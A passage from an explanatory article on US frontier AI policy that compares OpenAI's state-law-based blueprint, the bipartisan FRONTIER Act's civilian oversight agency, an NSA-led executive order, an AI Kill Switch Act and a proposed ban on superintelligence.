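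OpenAI's blueprint, published the day Trump signed his order, starts from state laws instead. Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, describes its "reverse federalism", which would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones. This would spare companies different rules in each state. It could also carry over the weakness of California's law, which lets each company write the safety policy it must follow.

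The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill, would put a civilian-led body in charge of frontier AI oversight. Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, argues that the public can see and question a civilian agency's work more easily than that of the national security agencies. By contrast, the head of the NSA decides which models the June order covers. A civilian agency could still keep its test questions secret while publishing its thresholds and its criteria for trusted partners.

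The Center describes the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act as early attempts to address some of these problems. Any power to switch off a model would work much better on closed models than on open ones.

A bill to ban superintelligence would be the most restrictive approach. If nobody could build such a system, officials wouldn't have to choose whom to trust with it. They would still need to define superintelligence precisely, recognise a forbidden project before it succeeded, and stop foreign developers from continuing.
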